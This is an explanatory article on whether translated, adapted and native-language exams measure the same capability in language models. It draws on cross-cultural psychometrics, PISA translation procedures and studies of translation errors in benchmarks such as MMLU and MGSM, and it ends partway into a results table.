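# Do translated and localised exams measure the same capability in a language model?

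## What would it take for two language versions of an exam to measure the same thing?

Developers of language models report much of what their models can do as exam scores. Most of these exams are in English, and many of their questions come from school, university and professional tests. Researchers who want to test a model in another language usually translate an English exam by machine, by hand or both. A few adapt the content to the place, or collect exams that local teachers and licensing boards wrote for their own candidates. Readers tend to take a lower score in Turkish or Swahili as a sign that the model is less capable in that language. That conclusion is sound only if the two versions measure the same thing, and psychologists who test people across cultures have known for decades that two versions can easily fail to do so.

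Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly on an English exam and 70% on the Turkish translation. The model may handle Turkish less well, for example by failing to produce a fact in Turkish that it produces in English. The translator may also have spoiled some questions. If a question about the voting age names no country, a Turkish reader would assume it is about Turkey, but the answer key may still give the American answer. Or the researchers may have used different instructions or worked examples for the two tests.

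Some of these causes are visible in published scores. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on local exam questions in 91 languages, once in the original language and once in English translation. On questions whose answer is the same everywhere, such as mathematics and physics, the small open model Llama 3.1-8B got 53.8% right in English but only 37.5% in the original languages, a gap that missing local knowledge can't explain. On facts recorded mainly in local sources, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did better in the original languages (75.2%) than in English (63.3%). The model may recall such facts more readily in the language that people write about them in, or the English versions may have lost something, since GPT-5.5 made them and nobody checked them all.

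How the test is run can produce a gap of this size on its own. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) used *INCLUDE*, an earlier collection of local exams, to test the model Aya-expanse-32B on the same questions with four sets of instructions. The instructions differed in language and in whether they mentioned the region. The model's scores ranged from 49.7% to 60.0%.

### Items, constructs and validity

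An item is an exam question with its answer options and official answer. The construct is the knowledge or ability that a test's makers want to measure, such as knowledge of chemistry. Validity is whether the test measures what its makers intend, a definition that *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) takes from psychology. A valid test must also be reliable, meaning that its results are consistent, but reliability isn't enough, because a model can score 70% on every run of an exam that measures the wrong thing.

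How to interpret the Turkish score depends largely on what the exam is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure knowledge of chemistry, weak Turkish makes the score understate what the model knows. If it is meant to measure the ability to answer chemistry questions in Turkish, weak Turkish should count against the model, and the 70% may be accurate. Published results often don't make clear which of the two the researchers meant to measure.

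A test item in a second language can be translated, adapted or native. A translated item keeps the content of the source item, usually an English one, and changes only the language. An adapted (or localised) item also changes content, such as names, units, laws or customs. A native item is originally written in the language of the test. For example, if an English arithmetic problem is about a car that covers 60 miles in two hours, the translated Turkish item keeps the miles, the adapted one uses kilometres, and a native item might be about the fare on an Istanbul ferry. In *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research*, He and van de Vijver (2012) describe the same options for psychological tests, calling them adoption, adaptation and assembly. Adoption is cheap and keeps scores open to comparison, but they warn that it can be a "quick and dirty" solution, suitable only where the original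 questions cover the construct adequately in every group.

### The tests that recur

MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, is the most often translated English exam. It has about 14,000 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Several subjects, such as US history, are specifically American. MMMLU is OpenAI's version of the exam in 14 languages.

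*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) covers English and 41 other languages. It uses professional translation and post-editing (a person's correction of machine output) for 14 of them, volunteers' translations for 11 and plain machine translation for 16. Annotators also reviewed 2,850 of the English questions, 50 per subject, and by majority vote marked 28% as needing knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Among the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. The culturally sensitive questions make up 68% of the humanities questions but only a few per cent of those in science and mathematics.

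EU20 is a suite of five English tests, including MMLU, that its makers translated into 20 European languages with the translation service DeepL. A later audit by some of the same researchers, *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026), found missing content in 678 of 280,840 translated MMLU items. The problem was worse in HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the best continuation of a short text. Of its 10,042 English originals, 327 had at least one translation with empty answer options.

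MGSM is a much smaller test, with 250 school arithmetic problems in English and ten other languages. According to *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), paid native speakers with at least two years' experience translated the problems after signing a declaration that they would not use machine translation, and the agency sent a random part of their work to another translator for checking. Every answer is a number written in the same digits in all languages, which removes one source of difference. Strong models now score too high for the test to separate them. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists scores between 78% and 89% for six models that are already old.

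INCLUDE contains only native items. Its makers gathered 197,243 questions in 44 languages from exams for schools, universities, professional certificates and regional licences, such as driving licences, in 52 countries. They classed 34.4% of the questions as independent of region. INCLUDE-2.0 extends this to 91 languages and more than 220,000 questions, and adds an English translation of every item.

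### Three kinds of bias

Cross-cultural psychologists call a test biased when differences in score don't correspond to differences in the trait or ability it is meant to measure. Van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment*, sort the causes into those that arise from the construct, the method or individual items.

Construct bias means that the thing being tested is not the same in both groups. One example is the Western intelligence test, which mostly measures reasoning, acquired knowledge and memory. In many non-Western settings, people count social skill as a larger part of intelligence, so a faithful translation leaves out part of what "intelligence" means there. MMLU's school subjects have a similar problem. The US history exam tests an American's knowledge of the national curriculum, but in Korean it becomes an exam in foreign history, and a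 better translation would not make it measure what Korean schools teach.

Method bias comes from how a test is given. Van de Vijver and Tanzer cite an experiment in which Scottish and Zambian children sorted miniature animals and vehicles equally well, but the Scottish children did better with photographs of the same objects. The audit of EU20 found a comparable problem in ARC, a set of school science questions with an easier and a harder part. Models often see a few solved examples before the question they have to answer. In English these examples come from the same part as the question, but in all 20 translations they come from a mixture of both, so the English and translated scores rest on slightly different procedures. Thellmann and colleagues did not measure how much this affects scores. Procedure clearly affected scores in the first MGSM experiments, where Google's PaLM solved 35.2%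 of the Swahili problems when it wrote out its working in Swahili and 44.4% when it wrote it in English.

Item bias, also known as differential item functioning (DIF), occurs when people of equal ability in two groups don't have the same chance of getting a particular question right. Van de Vijver and Tanzer imagine an international geography test with the question "What is the capital of Poland?" The question is a fair test of whether pupils know that one fact, but as a measure of general geographical knowledge it favours pupils in central Europe over pupils in Australia. Item bias can also come from a wrong word in a translation, which *Translating Tests*, a set of practical guidelines, names as a frequent cause.

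Method bias is the hardest of these to see in the results. It tends to move all the items together, so it looks just like a real difference between the groups. The usual statistics for DIF first remove the overall difference between versions and then look for items that still stand out, so they miss a uniform shift. Bias also depends on which groups are compared. A test that is biased between German and Japanese candidates may work well between Germans and Danes. Likewise, evidence that a Spanish version matches its English source doesn't carry over to the Telugu version.

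### How much can two versions share?

Miles and kilometres both measure distance, but nobody can compare distances in the two units without converting one of them. He and van de Vijver use this example to show that comparability is a property of the comparison, not of either measure. Comparability also comes in degrees. In the weakest case, two versions of an exam share only the construct. Both might test knowledge of chemistry, for example, but nobody knows how a score on one relates to a score on the other.

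In a stronger case the versions also share a unit of measurement but start from different zero points, as the Kelvin and Celsius scales do. For temperatures the offset is known, 273 degrees, but for tests it rarely is. A simple model of a test score shows what follows:

score = α + λ × ability + noise

Here λ is how much the score rises with ability, and α is the starting point. If λ is the same in English and Turkish but α is ten points lower in Turkish, a model of unchanged ability drops from 80 to 70 because of the test alone. Its two scores therefore don't show whether it is worse in Turkish. But if a second model falls from 80 to 60 on the same pair of exams, it has lost more than the first, because the ten-point difference affects both models and cancels out when their drops are compared. Two models' Turkish scores can also be compared with each other.

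The gap between 80 and 70 can be read as a difference in ability only if both λ and α are the same in the two versions. Van de Vijver and Tanzer call this full scale equivalence, and it assumes a comparison entirely free of bias. Percentages make the comparison harder still because scores near the top have little room to rise. On a test like MGSM, the same improvement in a model may add less to a high English score than to a lower Swahili one.

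Measurement invariance is the general form of the condition. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal definition by the psychometrician William Meredith from 1993. For an exam in several languages it comes to

P(answer | ability, language) = P(answer | ability)

The left side is the probability that a test-taker of a given ability gives a particular answer on a given language version. The right side is the same probability without the language specified. The two are equal when, for a test-taker of a given ability, knowing which version they took doesn't change the prediction of their answer. This must hold at every level of ability and for the wrong options as well as the right one. If a Turkish mistranslation makes option C tempting, invariance fails for that item, even if another item became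 easier and the total scores match. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found that about a third of the Global MMLU items they tested differed significantly in difficulty from the English versions.

Before applying the formula to a language model, whoever runs the test has to decide what "ability" means, because ability isn't observed directly and its definition can't be settled statistically. It has to be something that can be equal across languages. If it means knowledge of chemistry, a model that reads Turkish badly breaks invariance even on a flawless translation. If it means the ability to do chemistry in Turkish, the same drop in score reflects lower ability, and the formula may hold.

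### Two purposes

People use scores from other languages for at least two purposes, and each needs its own evidence.

One use of a translated exam is to compare a model with itself across languages, for example to see whether it does worse when the same question is in Turkish. This requires items with the same content, the same procedure in both languages, and versions that are as close to fully comparable as possible. It matters little whether anyone in Turkey would ask the question. An item on US accounting rules will do, provided that the translation is exact and the item makes clear which country's rules apply.

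An exam can also be used to predict how well the model will serve people who speak the language. An item about US accounting is close to useless for this, however good the translation. The items need to resemble what those people need to know, and higher scores need to go along with better answers in actual use. Native items have a large advantage, but it still matters which speakers they are meant to represent. Romanou and colleagues compared Spanish-speaking countries in INCLUDE-2.0 and found that asking about regional facts in Spanish instead of English helped models more than average on questions from Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average on questions from Panama and Uruguay.

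He and van de Vijver say that local validity and comparability can be incompatible goals. A test newly assembled for one place suits that place best, but in their view its scores can't be compared numerically with those from tests elsewhere. A developer who wants both local validity and comparability will probably need a separate exam for each.

### Are exams for people valid for language models at all?

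Sühr and colleagues raise an objection that would apply even if every translation were perfect. Psychologists calibrate a test on a defined group of people, such as English-speaking adults, and the meaning of a score depends on how answers relate to one another in that group. A language model does not come from that group, so the calibration may not hold for it, and the human construct may not apply to it either. They compare this to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that researchers must show measurement invariance between people and models before reading a model's score as a measure of intelligence or personality in the human sense.

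The evidence is strongest for personality questionnaires. A model that gives the same reply to every question can get an average score that looks human, because these questionnaires word some questions in reverse and the replies cancel out.

*AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports a more favourable result. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 answered a human questionnaire about accepting new technology, and their answers generally met the usual criteria for validity. This is some evidence that human instruments can work on models, but it comes from four old models and a questionnaire about attitudes, which is very different from an exam with right and wrong answers.

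A better reply is that exam scores can support more modest claims. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks (the standard tests of the field) are useful for ranking models. They cite work in which researchers rebuilt well-known image-recognition tests from scratch and found that accuracies changed a great deal but the order of the models stayed the same. They add that such rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, which commercial models don't have. Comparing one model's answers to matched items in two languages is more modest still, because it doesn't require any claim that the model resembles a human candidate. The objection rules out saying that a model is as good as a law graduate in English and somewhat worse in Turkish, but that it scored 80% on these items in English and 70% in Turkish can still be a plain fact about its performance.

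This reply only partly answers the objection, because invariance can also fail between models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a developer who trains a model further on legal text can raise its average without improving its chemistry. Two models that both lose ten points in Turkish may therefore have lost them in different subjects, which the overall score will not show.

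## How are translated exams for people made comparable?

Back-translation is the best-known way to check a translated exam. One bilingual person translates the exam from English into, say, Turkish. A second, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back, and the test-makers compare the two English texts. If the meaning has changed, they look for a mistake in the Turkish. The method appeals to test-makers in large part because they can do all this without reading Turkish.

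The classic study of back-translation is the psychologist Richard Brislin's *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970). Brislin wanted to know what affects the quality of a translation and how to tell whether two versions are equivalent. He had 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, who covered ten languages, translate or back-translate six essays on three subjects at two levels of difficulty. Some of his five criteria for equivalence concerned meaning. Others concerned whether people would respond in the same way to the original and the translation, which nobody can establish from the texts alone. According to Mohamed's *Are We Asking the Same Questions in Different Contexts* (2016), back-translation was one of four techniques that Brislin proposed in 1970. The others were giving both versions to bilinguals, having a committee work on the translation, and trying the translated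 test on people before using it.

Back-translation on its own works best on gross errors. It would immediately expose the one in a story translators like to tell, repeated in the National Academies' *Methodological Advances in Cross-National Surveys of Educational Achievement* (2002), in which "out of sight, out of mind" turned into "invisible, insane". It can miss smaller faults. A good back-translator may guess what a clumsy Turkish sentence was meant to say and write a clear English one. A word-for-word translation also tends to back-translate very well, however odd it reads to a Turkish candidate. Mohamed cites research on the English "and/or", which can help native English speakers, while its literal Spanish counterpart "y/o" can confuse native Spanish speakers. Back-translation misses this problem because "y/o" becomes "and/or" again.

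Two texts can also have the same meaning but differ in difficulty. The National Academies describe one country where the translated mathematics questions left out the reading difficulty of the originals, so that they would test only mathematics. This made them easier than the questions used in other countries and spoiled the comparison. Checking only that each question still required the same calculation would not have revealed the problem.

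### PISA, step by step

PISA is a test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run since 2000. According to the OECD, more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. The organisers want differences in results to reflect students' performance and nothing else, as the OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) put it in more formal terms. Their procedure doesn't depend on back-translation. Grisay, de Jong and colleagues (2007), in *Translation Equivalence across PISA Countries*, describe how it worked in the early rounds:

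1. The international team prepares the test in English and in French. Notes warn translators about likely problems and state the purpose of each reading question, so that the translated question can make the same demand on the student.
2. Each country's translators produce two separate versions in their own language, one from the English and one from the French. PISA recommends this but does not insist on it.
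3. The country merges the two into one national version. A national committee of experts helps with terminology and checks whether the questions suit 15-year-olds there, including whether they fit the curriculum.
4. Outside verifiers compare the national version with the sources. They are professional translators with native command of the language, whom the international team appoints and trains. The country can accept their corrections, reject them or find another solution, and the verifier then checks the finished booklets.
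5. Students sit a field trial. Analysts send each country a "dodgy items list", which includes questions that were unusually hard or easy there compared with other countries. If the country finds a plausible cause, it corrects the question.
6. The analysts make the same check after the main study. By then it is too late to reword anything, so in some cases they delete the question from the analysis.

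PISA provides a second source text, in French, because translators working from English alone are unsure how far they can depart from its wording. Slides by cApStAn (2019), the company that guides PISA's translation work, describe the French version as a benchmark for how freely to translate and a way to detect problems early. If the French has already rearranged a sentence to sound natural, a Turkish translator has some freedom to do the same. *Les problèmes de traduction dans le PISA* (2018) objects that most of the French "source" texts are themselves translations from English. This weakens the case for calling French an independent source, but it matters less for early detection, because translating a question into French can still reveal problems before dozens of other teams start work.

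The details have changed over the years. For the 2022 round, the OECD required two independent translations "from the source language(s)", so both could come from English, and a third person to reconcile them. The OECD also now treats odd items more flexibly. The annexes to the *PISA 2022 Technical Report* list "common and unique" item parameters by country and language. A unique parameter lets a question have its own difficulty in one country instead of sharing the international value. The question can still help measure students within that country, but it contributes little to comparing them with students elsewhere.

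For the 2029 round, cApStAn (2026) will give the national teams a machine translation in each PISA language as part of the double-translation design. The company plans to collect data on how useful this is to the translators. People will still reconcile and verify the translations, so the process will be closer to post-editing than to the plain machine translation used in many AI benchmarks.

### What the Test Commission requires

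The International Test Commission, an association concerned with good testing practice, has turned much of this experience into general rules. Its *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contain 18 guidelines in six groups.

Three rules apply before translation begins. The test-makers must have the test owner's permission, and must judge whether the construct and the content overlap enough between the two populations for the intended use of the scores. They should also prevent cultural and linguistic differences irrelevant to that use from affecting the results. A US history exam for Korean pupils could fail at this stage.

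Five more cover developing the new version. They call for a suitable translation design, and for translators and reviewers who know the languages, the cultures and the subject. The test-makers then need evidence that the instructions and questions mean much the same to both groups, that the format suits both, and that the version works in a pilot with real test-takers.

The four "confirmation" guidelines require evidence from a larger set of answers. The sample must be relevant and big enough, and the statistics must address the construct, the method and the individual items. The new version also needs its own evidence of reliability and validity, and an appropriate method for linking its scores to the original's. The remaining six guidelines cover administration, interpretation and documentation. Under one of them, scores may be compared between populations only to the extent that the test-makers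 have established invariance.

PISA took time to approach this demanding standard. The first edition of the guidelines already asked for "statistical evidence of the equivalence of questions for all intended populations." Grisay and colleagues write that the data from the 2000 and 2003 rounds did not allow formal reporting on this point, and that a much more systematic review began only with the field trial for the 2006 round.

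### A university entrance test in Hebrew and Russian

Candidates for Israeli universities take an entrance test that its makers write in Hebrew and translate into several languages, including Russian for immigrants. In *Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items*, Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci (1999) studied which types of item in the verbal section changed in difficulty in translation, and why. The section had analogies, sentence completions, logic questions and reading comprehension.

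The average scores of the two groups could not settle this, because the groups might differ in ability. The researchers used the Mantel-Haenszel method, which compares candidates whose total scores are similar. Within each band of total scores, the analyst counts Hebrew candidates who got the item right (a) and wrong (b), and Russian candidates who got it right (c) and wrong (d). With n for the number of candidates in the band, the method combines the bands into one ratio:

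α = Σ(a × d / n) / Σ(b × c / n)

An odds ratio of 1 means the item is equally hard for comparable candidates in both languages. Suppose that in one band 60% of the Hebrew candidates and 75% of the Russian candidates answer correctly. The odds of a right answer are 1.5 in Hebrew and 3 in Russian, so the ratio is 0.5 and the item favours the Russian version. The comparison depends on the total score that defines the bands. If many items have changed in difficulty, the total score has shifted too, and candidates in the same band may not be equally able.

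Allalouf and colleagues found DIF in 34% of the items. It was most common in analogies (65%), followed by sentence completions (45%). Most of the affected analogies favoured the Russian speakers, so translation had often made a question relatively easier. A panel of translators then suggested reasons for each case, mainly changes in word difficulty, item format and content, and differences in cultural relevance.

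Avi Allalouf later explained the pattern in an interview, cApStAn's *Translatability of test items and challenges in scoring and equating adapted tests* (2020). An analogy with four options may contain only ten words, so one word that is more common in Russian than in Hebrew can change the difficulty of the question. A single word matters much less in a long reading passage. Sentence completions translate less well because the translator usually has to change the structure of the sentence. Mathematics questions tend to translate well, except for wordy ones and those with terms that have no exact equivalent.

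Translators can repair some such items once they know the cause. *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items* (Allalouf, 2018) describes how a panel of translators and researchers revised 37 of the items with DIF, which new candidates then answered. DIF fell in 27 items, significantly in 12, and rose in eight, significantly in two. Although the panel had the statistics and a diagnosis to work from, it could identify the items it had made worse only by testing them again.

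DIF does not always mean that the translation is bad. In the interview, Allalouf says that in rare cases it reflects a real difference in what the two groups know. Subject experts should therefore review an item before anyone drops it, and keep it if the difference is relevant to what the test measures. Where test-makers use shared items to link the two score scales, dropping too many can also leave too few for the link.

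### How alike are the PISA versions?

Grisay and colleagues carried out a broader check on science questions from the PISA 2006 field trial. They first set aside 46 questions with severe flaws in both source versions and in many countries. They then took the estimated difficulty of the remaining 201 questions in each of 70 national versions. If the versions worked in the same way, the same questions would be hard in all of them, and the 70 sets of difficulties would follow one pattern, apart from chance variation.

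One common pattern accounted for 79.2% of the variation in difficulty. The same kind of analysis gave 82% for the PISA 2000 reading test and 91% for mathematics in 2003. To see how much of the rest was due to chance, the researchers simulated students answering questions that worked identically everywhere. Chance explained 2.4% on average, but 11% for the English version in Qatar, where only 60 to 70 students took each booklet. The researchers treated what remained as a tentative measure of bias.

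This remainder was small for more than two thirds of the versions. It was not clearly smaller for versions in English and French, the two source languages, than for translations into other Western or European languages, which is a good result for the procedure. But it was much larger in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern versions, ranging from 20% for the Arabic version in Israel to 43% for the Arabic version in Tunisia and the Azeri version in Azerbaijan. The group included high-scoring countries such as Japan and Korea as well as low-scoring ones, so weak students can't be the whole explanation.

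Bad translation may not be the main cause either. The remainder correlated strongly (0.75) with whether the language lay outside the Indo-European family, which includes most European languages, but only weakly (0.20) with the number of serious errors the verifiers had found. The error count is a poor guide to the quality of the final text, since countries corrected most of the errors before the trial. Language is also correlated with wealth, curriculum and culture, and the study could not fully separate their effects. The study recommended closer work on the Arabic and Chinese versions in particular.

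Tests that follow school curricula more closely may be harder to make comparable. TIMSS, another international school test, had less variation in common than PISA in mathematics (77.5% against 87.5%) when the researchers limited the comparison to the 22 countries in both studies and matched the mix of topics. They also cite a stricter analysis of TIMSS by Ercikan and Koh (2005), which compared answers to the English and French versions. Full equivalence was a good fit for four of eight booklets between English- and French-speaking Canadians, but for none between the United States and France. The comparability of English and French versions therefore depends on which countries' speakers are compared.

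These analyses, like the usual DIF statistics, do not detect a shift that affects every question equally. PISA relies on its translators and verifiers, and on keeping test conditions alike, to prevent such a shift.

### What carries over to language models

The work on the text is the easiest part to reuse in exams for language models. Two independent translations, notes on the purpose of each question and a check by an outside translator are still useful, because a wrong answer key misgrades students and models alike. The obstacle is mostly cost, since the PISA field trial had 247 science questions while MMLU has about 14,000, and benchmark makers often want dozens of languages. They could follow PISA's procedure for a small exam or for a sample of a large one.

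The statistics need more rethinking. Tunisian and German students differ in schooling, income and much else, and the methods above exist largely to separate those differences from the effects of the test. A single model can take the exam in every language, so this problem disappears. This is closest to Brislin's idea of giving both versions to bilinguals, and it has a similar weakness. A model trained mostly on English may recognise the English phrase behind a clumsy Turkish one and answer correctly where a Turkish reader would be confused. It may also have seen the English questions during training.

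About 1,400 students in Germany took each PISA booklet, while a benchmark maker might have only a few dozen models for a field trial. Many of those models would be trained on overlapping text or derived from one another, so their answers would give less independent evidence than answers from the same number of students. Whether DIF statistics still work under these conditions is a separate problem.

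Human reviewers also rely on what they know about people. A national committee can say whether 15-year-olds have studied a topic, and a translator can say that a word is too rare for most school-leavers. Neither judgement applies directly to a model, which has followed no national curriculum and may have had the rare word in its training data thousands of times. Simplifying the wording of a mathematics question made it easier for students, but may do little for a model that already understands the longer version. So the items flagged in the Hebrew–Russian study are not necessarily the ones a model would get wrong, and a benchmark maker would have to collect the evidence again from models. Checking revisions is easier with models, because a benchmark maker can put a revised question to the same models the same afternoon, whereas Allalouf needed new candidates to find out which of his 37 revisions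 had worked.

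## How does translation make a question harder or easier?

The most damaging translation errors change an item's question but leave its official answer the same. A model can then understand the translation perfectly and still be marked wrong. The EU20 suite of DeepL translations has many such items. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) gives several that a model solved in English and failed in translation. One French item translates "wrong", meant as a moral judgement, as "Faux", which means factually false. A Danish science item replaces a shorter stopping distance with a shorter stopping time. A Slovenian arithmetic problem changes feet and cubic feet to metres and cubic metres, so the official answer no longer follows.

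Changing the units is harmless if a problem uses only one unit, because the arithmetic stays the same. It causes errors when the problem also involves a conversion, or when the translator changes the number too. In another Danish problem, a boy lives 3 km from school instead of 2 miles. The conversion is sensible for a Danish reader, but the official answer still depends on the 2.

Some errors leave an item with no clear answer. In a Slovenian ethics item, two answer options became identical. A French medical item describes a 14-year-old boy who has grown breasts, then refers to him as "cette patiente", a female patient, for whom breast growth would be normal. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, checked 228 Chinese items from OpenAI's MMMLU against the English originals and found two history items whose Chinese and English versions were entirely different questions.

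Human translators also make such mistakes. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found them in MGSM, an arithmetic test translated by paid native speakers. The German version of one problem asks how many girls are in the scouts instead of how many are not. In another problem, a glass costs $5 but "every second glass" costs 60% of that. The German version says "each additional glass", which lowers the price of ten glasses from $40 to $32. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a Chinese problem about five apartment complexes with eight vacant apartments in each. The translation makes every apartment vacant, which raises the answer from 40 to 500.

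Other errors have little effect on scores. One German MGSM problem has "Thursday" where the English has "Tuesday", which strictly speaking makes it unanswerable. Most models still gave the intended answer. The number of errors in a translated test is therefore a poor guide to how much they lower scores.

### Separate translation of questions and options

Many automatic pipelines translate the question and the answer options separately. This can spoil an item even if each translation is correct on its own, because in many languages the words of the question have to agree grammatically with the words of the answer.

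*Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) gives a Ukrainian example from Winogrande, a test in which the model decides which of two nouns belongs in a gap. In the item, people worry that wine will ruin a bed and a blanket, but one of the two "was not ruined". In English, "was" fits either noun. In Ukrainian, the verb ending changes with gender, and "bed" is neuter while "blanket" is feminine. An existing translation used the neuter ending, which gives away the official answer, "bed". A model that knows Ukrainian gender well can pick it without thinking about wine. A feminine ending would have pointed to the wrong option and made the item harder. The paper's own translation prints all the possible endings side by side.

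Translation software makes other errors with short options when it isn't given the question. In Ukrainian versions of MMLU, the option "Only I", which refers to statement number I, became the Ukrainian for "only me".

Ungrammatical translation can lower a model's score even when the meaning is clear. MLAMA, a test of factual knowledge, uses sentence templates that were translated once and then filled with different names. This can produce ungrammatical sentences in Slavic languages, where a name's ending depends on its role in the sentence. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, used Google Translate and ChatGPT to translate whole sentences instead. Scores rose significantly in the four Slavic languages they studied, and five languages from other families showed similar patterns. The ungrammatical prompts had therefore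 hidden some of the models' factual knowledge.

Yukhymenko and colleagues made new translations of four tests in up to eight languages, translating each question together with its answer options. Four models of 4 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored higher on average on these than on existing translations, by 3.4 points on Winogrande and 0.9 on MMLU. The researchers take the higher scores as further evidence of better translation, which is risky because scores also rise when a test gives away its answers. Their Bulgarian results also complicate the claim. All four models did better on an older Winogrande translation made with the help of professionals than on the new automatic one, and three of the four did better on the older MMLU.

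### What do the errors cost?

Examples like these show that errors can lower scores, but not by how much. Thellmann and colleagues estimated the reduction from 651 item–language pairs, each one item in one EU20 language. The items came from MMLU, the science test ARC, and GSM8K, the source of MGSM's arithmetic problems. Eight models of roughly 6 to 111 billion parameters (seven for GSM8K) answered the items in English and in translation, which gave 4,993 observations.

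For each observation the researchers recorded whether the model answered the translated item correctly, along with three other yes-or-no facts. T is 1 if the translation has at least one error. S is 1 if the English source has a fault of its own, such as the ARC item with "terrestrial plants" where the author meant planets. EN is 1 if the same model solved the item in English. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors together affect the chance of a yes-or-no outcome:

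P(correct in translation) = σ(β₁ × T + β₂ × S + β₃ × EN + controls)

The function σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1, and the controls account for differences between languages, tests and models. The EN term helps distinguish translation problems from items that are simply hard, since a model's failure on an item in both languages is little evidence about the translation.

Language models marked the translation errors because doing it by hand would have taken too long. With GPT-5.2's markings, an error was associated with a drop of 6.76 points in the chance of a correct answer (95% confidence interval 3.11 to 10.61). Three other language models' markings gave drops between 5.6 and 7.5 points. Markings from xCOMET-XXL, a program built to judge translations, gave a drop of 4.6 points, with an interval that just reaches zero. For items that a model had solved in English, the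 drop with GPT-5.2's markings was larger, at 8.98 points. Faults in the English source were associated with a smaller drop of about 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Leaving these faults out of the regression changed the estimate for translation errors by about half a point at most.

To find the effect on a whole test, the researchers multiplied the drop by the share of observations with an error, which was 63%:

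0.63 × 6.76 ≈ 4.3 points

In this sample, the models answered 73.0% of questions correctly in English and 58.9% in translation, a gap of about 14 points. Even if translation errors account for 4.3 points of that gap, that is less than a third of it.

The true figure may be lower than 4.3 points. The fitted regression can also predict what each model would have scored if no translation had contained an error. With GPT-5.2's markings, the predicted gains are only 2.0 to 2.5 points, and their intervals include zero. The two calculations use the same markings and should roughly agree, so 4.3 is better read as the upper end of a range. The predicted gains also depend heavily on the annotator. They are 3.6 to 4.6 points with Mistral-Large's markings and just over one point with LLaMA-4's.

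Removing the errors in this way hardly changed the order of the eight models, with a rank correlation above 0.999. Thellmann and colleagues conclude that translation errors act like a roughly uniform penalty, so a ranking on translated items can be sound even though the scores are too low. But the regression uses a single β₁ for all eight models. With GPT-5.2's markings, an error multiplies every model's odds of a right answer by 0.67, which turns a 60% chance into 50% and a 90% chance into 86%. Removing the same penalty from every model will rarely change their order, so the stable ranking is largely a result of the method. A regression with a separate β₁ for each model could have shown whether errors hurt some models more than others.

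The analysis is correlational, since translation errors were not assigned to items at random. A long or technical item gives the translator more chances to make a mistake, and it may also be harder for a model in Slovenian even when translated perfectly. The EN term accounts for difficulty that already shows in English, but not for this extra difficulty, so a marked error may partly be a sign of a hard item. T is also 1 for both a slightly awkward phrase and a reversed meaning, and combining them understates how much serious errors hurt performance.

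### Repairing the errors and asking again

A more direct test is to correct the translation and give the item to the same model again. Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024) did this in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* with 1,194 MMLU items on philosophy, US foreign policy and miscellaneous subjects. They translated the items into Spanish, once with Microsoft's Azure Translator and once with ChatGPT, and gave GPT-4 the English originals and both translations.

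GPT-4 solved 69 items in English that it got wrong in Azure's Spanish. Two experts checked these and found translation problems in 59. One item asks for an English landscape painter, and the right answer is John Constable. Azure had translated his name as "Juan Alguacil", roughly "John Bailiff", but left the other three painters alone, and GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds. The experts sorted the problems into six types:

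- translated proper names, such as "Esteban Rey" for Stephen King
- wrong technical terms
- words left in English
- film titles, measures and other content that needed adapting to Spain
- changes of meaning, such as "old" for "older"
- grammatical errors, including options whose gender doesn't match the question

One item, about what people meant by the "American multiplication table", could not be fixed. The phrase is an old expression for the rapid growth of the US population. Spanish has no equivalent, the literal translation means nothing, and an explanation would give away the answer.

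After the experts corrected the faulty translations, GPT-4 got 34 of the 69 items right. ChatGPT's translations were better to begin with. GPT-4 lost 57 items in that version, and the experts found problems in 25 of them. Correcting those problems recovered about a quarter of the 57. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a later item-by-item analysis of Spanish MMLU (Plaza Ortiz et al., 2025), which also traced a significant share of the models' errors to the translation.

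The 34 recovered items amount to 2.8 points on the whole set, but the corrections probably don't account for all of that gain. Plaza and colleagues looked only at items that GPT-4 had already got wrong in Spanish. A model's answers vary somewhat between attempts, so it will get some of these right on a second try whatever the wording. GPT-4's scores also imply that it solved 21 items in Azure's Spanish that it had missed in English, and the translation can hardly have improved all of those. Asking the uncorrected Spanish items a second time would have been a simple control. The method also misses any item that a faulty translation made easier, because GPT-4 would have answered it correctly and nobody would have checked it.

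Peter and colleagues repaired MGSM in a similar way. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate each item that most of the strong models failed. The table shows the percentage of problems that a strong and a weaker model solved before and after the corrections. The same improved software read the answers each time, so the changes come only from the items.

| Language | Gemini 2.5 Pro, original | Gemini 2.5 Pro, corrected | Gemma 3 12B, original | Gemma 3 12B, corrected |
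|---|---|---|---|---|
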